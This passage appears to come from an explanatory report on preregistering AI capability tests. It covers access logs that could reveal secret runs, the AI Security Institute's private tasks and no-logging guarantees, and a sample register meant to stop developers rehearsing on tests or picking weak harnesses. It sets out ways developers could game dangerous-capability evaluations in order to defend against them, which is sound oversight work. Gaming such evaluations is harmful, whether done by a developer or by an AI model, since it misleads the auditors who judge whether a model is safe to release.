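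A developer's computers can record when someone ran a model and on which tasks, so an auditor could search these access logs for secret runs made before the plan was deposited. Vaccaro wants researchers to archive complete logs so that others can reproduce their work. Using logs to check whether a plan came before the runs is still only an idea, and the auditor would need some assurance that the developer had not deleted or withheld any.

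The AI Security Institute approves its test plan before it has access to the model, so its staff cannot have tried the test on that model first. Keeping the tasks private as well is safer, because the developer can then practise only on similar ones. NIST began a programme in 2026 that scores models on test data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that interpret images as well as text, so NIST has tried the method, but not on dangerous abilities.

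An outside tester usually has to send its private tasks to a model on the developer's computers, where the company could record them. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. A tester without such a guarantee would have to replace the tasks after each use.

The sample record combines these defences. An outside tester chooses the tasks, so the developer cannot rehearse on them. The test has to use whichever harness does better in tuning, so the developer gains nothing by registering a weak one. A developer could still try its model on similar tasks and call in the outside tester only if it expected a low score. A register would not show a test that nobody had entered, so this defence depends on a rule like the one the journal editors adopted. Under such a rule, a developer could use a test result to justify releasing a model only if it had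 registered the test first.
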